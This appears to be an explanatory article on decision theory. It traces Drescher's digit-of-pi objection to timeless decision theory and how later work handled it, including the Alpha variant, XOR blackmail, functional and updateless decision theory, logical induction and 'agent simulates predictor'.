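Drescher wasn't convinced that observation and proof are different sources of mathematical knowledge. Suppose he gives a conjecture to an automatic theorem prover, which reports that it is true. He said that he has presumably learned this by mathematical reasoning, which the machine carried out, rather than by observing its output, because otherwise TDT would make even worse errors. But then the predictor could simulate the universe far enough to establish that its laws and initial conditions lead to a million dollars in the box, and tell the agent so. The agent could keep its eyes shut and rely on a mathematical fact about the universe. One could even regard the universe as a computer that computes its own consequences, in which case every observation is a result of mathematical reasoning.

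This is a serious problem for a rule that sorts facts by how the agent learned them. The causal boundary does better, because it depends on whether anyone has already computed D. The predictor has to compute D to work out that the box is full, so the boundary applies whether the agent looks in the box or reads a theorem about it. A proof that exactly one of D and E is true would be a harder case if it never evaluated D, because the causal boundary would then seem to let the agent's choice determine the digit. Yudkowsky had asked Drescher for a mistaken dependence that rested on mathematical reasoning alone, and the simulated universe isn't quite one.

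Drescher also suspected that the rule was circular. Even with F drawn as a physical effect, the agent can still infer E from C and F together, so something has to forbid that inference. Yudkowsky wanted the agent to use causal arrows when it sees a physical fact that depends on a decision it is still making, without forbidding every inference from a physical sign to a mathematical fact. But the original definition of "depends" relates one computation to another, not a computation to a box of money. Drescher argued that the arrows can't define the term either, because the agent needs to know what depends on what before it can draw them.

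The charge is weaker for Drescher's own problem than for others. In Drescher's problem, the predictor has explained how it fills the box, so the agent can draw the arrows into F from ordinary causal knowledge. The agent needs a logical link only between C and D, which it can infer because it knows that the simulator reproduces its decision. With Agent X, the agent knows only that two decisions match, and it has to decide why they match before it can apply the rule.

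Yudkowsky conceded that his proposal needed an explicit rule. Under this rule, an agent evaluating a choice should keep in the causal graph any mathematical knowledge that it gained by observing effects of its decision, or effects of what its decision logically implies. He wrote that he could hope the rule was a special case of something more elegant, "but it would only be hope". Drescher suggested writing out both versions of TDT in full and defining "dependence" in each. He told another commenter that neither proposal was definite enough yet for him to tell what an agent using it would decide.

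### A simpler ban and a game with three boxes

A commenter proposed a blunter repair that would forbid any inference from one mathematical fact to another through a physical one. In Drescher's problem, this would block the step from the money in the box back to pi. The agent would first derive what it could from its decision by mathematical proof alone, then place those results in a causal graph and proceed as a causal decision theorist would.

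Another commenter replied with a game in which the agent needs the forbidden inference. The agent picks a box, *b*, and a hidden computation has already produced a number, *n*. Both are 0, 1 or 2. The payoff is 10^((*n* + *b*) mod 3), so the agent gets 1, 10 or 100. Before choosing, the agent sees a clue equal to (*n* − *p*) mod 3, where *p* is an infallible prediction of *b*.

Suppose the clue is 0, so that *n* equals the predicted choice. If the agent is going to pick box 0, then *n* is 0 and it should have picked box 2. If it is going to pick box 2, then *n* is 2 and it should have picked box 0. But if it is going to pick box 1, then *n* is 1 and box 1 is the best choice. In general, the agent should pick the clue plus 1 (mod 3), which always pays 100:

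| Hidden number (*n*) | Clue | Box picked (*b*) | (*n* + *b*) mod 3 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100 |

An agent under the ban can't use the clue to learn anything about *n*. If it ignores the clue and the three values of *n* are equally likely, it averages (1 + 10 + 100) / 3 = 37.

One reader asked whether the game was well defined, since the clue depends on a prediction of what the agent will do after seeing it. The game's inventor replied that a consistent clue always exists. This is true for an agent that picks the clue plus 1, but not for every agent. If an agent picks box 0 on seeing 0, box 2 on seeing 1 and box 1 on seeing 2, the predictor has no consistent clue to show unless *n* is 0. Still, the game is well defined for the agents that matter here, and the ban costs them money.

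The game also makes it harder to choose a probability for the digit in Yudkowsky's version. An agent that holds *n* fixed at its prior gains nothing from the clue and averages 37, as it would under the ban. An agent that updates *n* on the clue, using a forecast of what it will pick, can find the winning rule, because picking the clue plus 1 is the only definite forecast that is still best to follow once the agent believes it. But this updating also allows an agent to reason its way into two-boxing in Drescher's problem. Wei Dai's approach avoids the conflict by comparing whole rules for responding to the clue.

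### The paper of 2010

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* contains parts of the second route but doesn't adopt it as a rule. As in his 2009 outline, the result of a computation has its own node, with arrows to the devices that display it. If we draw Drescher's problem this way, the digit is a separate parent of the full box, and surgery on C doesn't change it. But the chapters on timeless decision diagrams and the decision procedure give no rule about causal boundaries and no graph of which mathematical facts make others true. Yudkowsky says that efficiently combining uncertainty about proofs with uncertainty about physical mechanisms is beyond the scope of the essay. He also postpones the formal algorithm because he wants to add steps related to ratifiability, Richard Jeffrey's requirement that a choice should still look best to an agent who expects to make it.

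In the paper, Yudkowsky also gives up the distinction Drescher attacked, between mathematical facts learned by proof and those learned by observation. He writes that anyone who infers the result of a computation does so by observing some physical process, whether in a calculator, in neurons, or with pencil and paper. If so, an agent can't separate the two kinds of fact, and a repair has to rely on something like the causal boundary instead.

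The closest case in the paper is Martin Gardner's 1974 variant of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds a large integer on a piece of paper, and the agent gets $1 million if the integer is prime. The predictor chose a prime if and only if it expected the agent to one-box, and the agent cannot test the number. Gardner objected that no act of will can turn a composite number into a prime. Yudkowsky agrees, but adds that an agent can't change its own decision either, because the decision is also the fixed output of a fixed computation. He prefers to say that the agent "determines" the outcome.

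In Gardner's case, a different prediction would have put a different number on the paper, so no fact about primes has to change. This explanation doesn't work for Drescher's problem, because the predictor picks *i* at random. One commenter suggested that the agent's choice leads the predictor to pick a suitable *i*, but another answered that any sufficiently large *i* is suitable. Yudkowsky's response to Gardner also rules out an easy defence of one-boxing in Drescher's problem. If an agent can determine an outcome that is already fixed, the fact that pi is fixed doesn't show that the agent's choice doesn't determine the digit.

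When a predictor is reliable but fallible, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction. He calls his reasoning for this "somewhat ad-hoc" and attributes this to using causal networks for relations between mathematical propositions, for which they are not obviously suited. He writes that if someone shows that the arrow leads an agent to imagine a world it could know to be inconsistent, it will be necessary to discard that solution and look for a better one.

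## What later decision theory did with the difficulty

One later problem openly borrows Drescher's xor condition. A better-known one resembles it closely, but its inventors do not mention him.

### The Alpha variant

In March 2010, Stuart Armstrong introduced a problem in *Omega's subcontracting to Alpha* that he described as a variant built on Drescher's xor problem. A friend, Alpha, tosses a coin (or checks whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even) to decide whether to put £1,000,000 in an envelope, then sends the envelope to the agent. Before the agent opens it, Omega appears with a £10 note and says that it predicted the agent would refuse the note if and only if the envelope holds the million.

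Refusing seems to bring £1,000,000, and accepting only £10. An agent that reasons as TDT did about the digit of pi will refuse, because each supposed choice tells it exactly what Alpha did. But Alpha took no account of the agent, and sends the envelope whether or not Omega turns up. The agent's choice affects only whether Omega can truthfully make its statement:

| Envelope | Agent that would refuse | Agent that would accept |
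|---|---|---|
| Full (probability ½) | Omega appears; £1,000,000 | Omega stays away; £1,000,000 |
| Empty (probability ½) | Omega stays away; nothing | Omega appears; £10 |
| Average | £500,000 | £500,005 |

Accepting is therefore better by £5 on average. Everyone who refuses the note is a millionaire, but only because Omega never offers it to refusers with empty envelopes. One commenter compared refusing to taking a dietary supplement and selling it to lottery winners, so that people who take it are more likely to be winners.

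The commenter Vladimir Nesov put the argument in symbols. Let *t* be 1 if the agent would accept the note and 0 if it would refuse. Let A be 1 if the envelope is full, and O(*t*, A) be 1 if Omega appears. The payoff is then

V(*t*) = 1,000,000 × A + 10 × *t* × O(*t*, A).

The first term doesn't contain *t*, so V(1) can never be less than V(0). TDT could not justify writing A without *t*. Nesov's formula, like Wei Dai's world program, assumes that the coin or the digit is independent of the choice.

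The table assumes that Omega appears whenever its statement would be true. If it appears only some of the time, the £5 shrinks in proportion. Several readers at first thought that Omega had set up the whole situation, so that an agent it didn't visit would get no envelope. In that case, refusers average £500,000 and accepters only £5, so the agent should refuse. Armstrong edited the post to rule out that reading. If Omega instead always appeared, and told some agents that they would refuse if and only if the envelope was *empty*, an agent that accepted every note would average £500,010.

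Yudkowsky said he would take the £10. He reasoned that if he were the sort of person who refused it, Omega would have told him something else, but the digit of pi would have been the same. He added that he still couldn't quite say how to compute this formally.

### XOR blackmail

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a problem called "Evidential Blackmail". An AI system that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the system perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. If there is no scandal and the system would pay, or there is a scandal and it would not, she sends it a message that explains this rule and asks for $100 million.

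If she sends the message whenever her rule allows, a system that pays loses $100 million in 99.6% of cases and $150 million in the rest, for an average loss of $100.2 million. A system that refuses loses an average of $0.6 million.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) retold the case as "XOR blackmail". A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she won't. An evidential decision theorist who has the letter is certain that she has no termites if she pays and has them if she refuses. She would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, so she pays.

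Her payment doesn't affect whether she has termites. If their prior probability is *p*, and the predictor sends the letter whenever its condition holds, a policy of paying costs an extra $1,000 × (1 − *p*) on average. Evidential theorists often respond to such cases by saying that an agent who knows her own inclinations well enough will learn nothing more from her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this doesn't help here, because she pays even if she knows beforehand that she will.

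Causal decision theorists and agents that follow functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT that the 2017 paper introduces, both refuse to pay. The causal theorist supposes that if she had paid, the letter would still have come and the termites would still be there, which would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake. The FDT agent supposes that if its decision procedure had returned "pay", the predictor would have foreseen this and, with termites in the house, would not have sent the letter.

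The letter has the same role as the full box in Drescher's problem. Each appears when exactly one of two things is true, a prediction about how the agent will respond to it and a fact that the response can't affect. By Yudkowsky's 2009 definition of dependence, the termites would "depend" on the choice as soon as the agent read the letter, and TDT would pay. The following comparison applies that definition and the other theories to all three problems:

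| Problem | Evidential theory, and TDT with the 2009 definition | Causal theory | FDT, if the outside fact is held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drescher's full box | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Take one box |
| Alpha's envelope | Refuse the £10 | Take the £10 | Take the £10 |
| XOR blackmail | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

Drescher's case is thus a harder test for a theory like FDT than the other two. An agent can get those right by ignoring every non-causal connection, but in Drescher's problem it must let the prediction vary with its choice while keeping the digit fixed.

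Despite the resemblance, none of these works traces XOR blackmail to Drescher. Yudkowsky and Soares credit it to Soares and Fallenstein, whose references do not include Drescher. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves cite his 2006 book for the transparent boxes and name him among those with similar ideas, but do not mention his digit problem in connection with the letter. Yudkowsky's short account, *termite dilemma*, does not mention him either. Yudkowsky had discussed Drescher's problem at length in 2010, so an influence is possible but undocumented.

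The evidence that Drescher's objection shaped FDT is also thin. A commenter on *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* had read that TDT "makes the mistake of conditioning on observations". The commenter, a reader rather than one of FDT's authors, guessed that this referred to Drescher's problem and presumed that FDT solved it in the same way as UDT.

### The graph that FDT takes as given

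An FDT agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)],

where V is the value of the outcome, P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, and *x* is what the agent has observed. "Do" stands for graph surgery. The agent does not condition P on *x*. A different observation instead changes which node it operates on, because what the procedure returns on seeing a full box is a different fact from what it returns on seeing an empty one.

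Applied to Drescher's problem, the formula gives the answer he wanted, provided that the digit isn't downstream of the decision in G. But the formula can also be used with a graph that has an arrow from the decision to the digit, and then the agent would two-box. FDT removes the step that produced this mistaken arrow in TDT, but it does not provide a general rule for deciding which arrows belong in the graph.

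Yudkowsky and Soares say they wanted an operation that supposes any mathematical sentence true and revises all other probabilities to match, but they didn't know how to define one, so they made the graph G an input. They call working out the dependencies in such a graph from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" for the theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), a later presentation of FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy*, also relies on subjunctive dependence, the relation that G is supposed to represent.

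Soares and Fallenstein had tried to do without a graph. In their proof-based version of UDT, the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looks for a proof that some policy leads to each one, and adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof. This method can fail when the agent provably doesn't choose a certain policy. Suppose a program always returns "Low", and the policies High, Medium and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. One can prove that the program doesn't return "Medium". Anything follows from a false supposition, so one can also prove that if the program returned "Medium", it would get 3. The procedure may therefore recommend Medium as the best policy for that program.

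An agent that evaluates itself in this way avoids the problem. If it proved that it would not choose a policy, it would then choose that policy, and its proof system would be inconsistent. Soares and Fallenstein thought this trick left the main question open, because it doesn't explain what *would* happen if a fixed program gave a different output.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, made this gap one of his main complaints. He had refereed the 2017 paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he later published parts of his report. He had three worries about supposing that FDT returns an answer it doesn't in fact return:

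- If FDT's suppositions work like those in a proof by contradiction, anything follows from them. On the supposition that FDT recommends two-boxing, the large box is empty, but it also contains a million dollars and a round square.
- An agent that makes such a supposition presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic. But arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, so the agent's revised degrees of belief no longer obey the laws of probability. This also threatens the paper's claim that an existing theorem about rational preference, due to James Joyce, applies to FDT.
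- A claim about what FDT returns isn't about one event at one time. If FDT had given another answer to this problem, would it still give the same answers to other problems? If not, an agent might choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act somewhere else.

The third worry is close to Drescher's. An agent that supposes something false about a computation needs to know which other facts about computations to keep, whether they concern FDT's answer to another problem or a digit of pi.

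Schwarz asked why the agent shouldn't instead suppose something possible, namely that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain act in this problem. This would avoid the contradiction but wouldn't settle Drescher's problem, because an agent that sees the full box could still infer that if it is the two-boxing kind, the digit must be zero. It would need some other reason not to use that inference.

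Defenders of FDT reply that causal decision theory also takes its counterfactuals as given. That theory needs a causal graph, but its formula includes no method for constructing one. Soares and Fallenstein add that it isn't obvious how to draw a graph in which the agent's act is a single node, when the agent is a collection of transistors that may overheat.

The reply shows that an unexplained graph isn't by itself a reason to reject FDT, but the two theories are not in the same position. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that Pearl has given a compelling account of how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, and that nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. A defender on LessWrong has argued that the difference may be smaller than it looks, because a robot that plays repeatedly against an exact copy of itself would probably find it easier to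 learn that it controls the copy than that the two are causally independent.

Work from 2026 continues both sides of this dispute. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) represents a decision problem as a set of equations and performs graph surgery by replacing one equation with a chosen value. One condition is that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. TDT's treatment of the digit can meet this condition, because the digit stays the same when an agent that will one-box supposes one-boxing. The mistake appears only when the agent supposes the choice it won't make. The equations give the right answer for both choices if the digit's equation leaves out the decision, but whoever builds the model has to write it that way.

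*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) disputes the claim that FDT makes its followers richer. Its cases run from a lesion that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, through a lesion that affects which decision rule people use, to Newcomb's problem. It argues that an FDT agent should smoke in the second case, since it doesn't matter to the agent what other people with the same decision function do. One-boxers often ask causal theorists why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. According to the paper, if that question has any force against causal theory, it has equal force against FDT in the paper's concrete version of Newcomb's problem. Whether FDT's followers end up rich there depends on which correlations count as dependence on their decision, and FDT has no general test for that.

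### A digit of pi as the coin

UDT avoids Drescher's problem by not updating on what the agent sees. The agent in his problem can't calculate the digit, so it doesn't matter whether the agent would update on what it proves. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a LessWrong post that takes its problem from Wei Dai, considers an agent that can calculate the digit.

The post replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with the millionth digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks for the $100, and if it is odd, Omega gives the $10,000 to agents that would have paid. The agent must choose its decision algorithm while it still gives each parity a probability of one half, but it will be able to calculate the digit by the time Omega asks.

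Suppose an AI has to write a successor program that will face this offer, and the AI receives the proceeds. The AI only has to decide whether the program will pay. Paying is a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, which is worth $4,950 on average. An AI willing to bet on digits of pi should therefore write a program that pays even after proving that the digit is even. An agent that always acts as it would have wanted to commit itself must also pay in that case. It would need a permanent "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it keeps using even after proving some of the statements false. The post acknowledges that this is strange, because to the program it may look like paying someone because 2 + 2 = 4.

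One commenter thought the problem was ill-defined, because if the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, but an agent that verified the digit correctly would have found it odd. Another suggested that Omega should compare proofs. If the shortest proof from "the digit is even" to "the agent pays" is much shorter than any proof from it to "the agent doesn't pay", Omega should count the agent as a payer. Somebody then asked why an agent should lose money just because the digit had a short proof. The original poster, who liked the rule, answered that a coin is useful here only if it is harder to work out than simple facts about the agent.

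The other objection was that observations and proofs play different roles in UDT. An agent that sees a full box learns where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds, some with full boxes and some with empty ones, whereas an agent that proves a digit is even learns something about the collection itself. On this view, UDT's reason for ignoring observations doesn't apply to proofs, and the commenter tentatively concluded that the agent should not pay. Another reader doubted the distinction and imagined an ordinary fact locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem, so that not knowing the fact feels exactly like not knowing the answer.

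An agent that ignores a proof when choosing a policy can still choose a policy that uses the proof. Suppose we add to Drescher's case that his agent could calculate the digit after seeing the million, and that the predictor's simulation included this calculation. The agent could two-box if the digit was zero and one-box otherwise. The large box would then always be full, and the agent would average $1,000,100, compared with $900,100 for one-boxing regardless of the digit. An agent with a permanent logical prior and an agent that updated on its proof would both choose this policy. They disagree in the mugging because the payment there depends on what the agent would do after proving something false.

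### Better probabilities for mathematics

Both the digit problem and the mugging require probabilities for mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that no satisfactory theory of such probabilities existed. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed one the following year, called "logical induction". Their algorithm works like a market in mathematical sentences. A sentence's price is its probability, and the traders are programs that trade to profit from patterns in the prices. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of pi, the algorithm learns to give each possible value of such a digit a probability of about 0.1, long before it can calculate the digit.

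Logical induction supplies the probability of 0.1 that Drescher assumed. TDT's inference from the full box to the digit was correct as a belief, so a good logical inductor will make it too. But logical induction doesn't supply a decision rule that leaves this inference out when the agent chooses.

Conditional probabilities are also hard to estimate for acts that the agent won't perform. The probability of an outcome given an act is a ratio whose denominator is the probability of the act. As the agent becomes sure that it won't two-box, that denominator approaches zero, and the agent gets little or no experience to correct a bad estimate of what two-boxing would bring. A year after logical induction appeared, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that they still lacked a formal definition of conditional probability for false logical sentences.

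*Embedded Agency* (2019) relates difficulties of this kind to how standard theories model an agent. They tend to treat the agent as outside its environment and larger than it, and to leave out the agent's reasoning about itself. Such an agent doesn't need to suppose that its own program, running inside the world, returns something other than what it actually returns.

Logical induction also leaves open which of its stages should serve as a permanent logical prior. Its prices are close to arbitrary at a very early stage, but by a late stage they may already reflect the digit's actual value, in which case the bet that made paying attractive in the mugging is no longer available.

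### Agent simulates predictor

In April 2010, two months after the digit problem, Drescher proposed another test of what "depends on" should mean, called "agent simulates predictor". He distilled it from versions of the prisoner's dilemma that Wei Dai and others had discussed. An agent with a lot of computing power faces Newcomb's problem. The predictor has much less computing power, and forecasts the agent's choice by reasoning about the agent in general terms instead of simulating it. The agent can simulate the predictor fully and learn its forecast.

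Once the agent knows the forecast, it no longer treats the forecast as depending on its choice, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can work out that the agent will reason this way, so it leaves the large box empty. A weaker agent that couldn't run the simulation might have taken one box and left with a million.

Yudkowsky's 2009 definition requires that supposing a choice reveal something *new*. In the later problem, the prediction therefore stops depending on the agent's choice once the agent gains knowledge that leaves nothing new to infer. This failure is the reverse of the one in the digit problem, where gaining knowledge makes the digit start to depend on the choice. Yudkowsky's causal boundary was a response to the failure in the digit problem and doesn't address the one in the later problem. An agent could avoid the later failure by choosing its policy without using the result of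 its simulation, but it would then have to set aside a result it had computed, as in the mugging with a digit of pi.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which greater predictive power does similar harm. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, and writes 9. The agent simulates the human, sees the 9, and writes 1.
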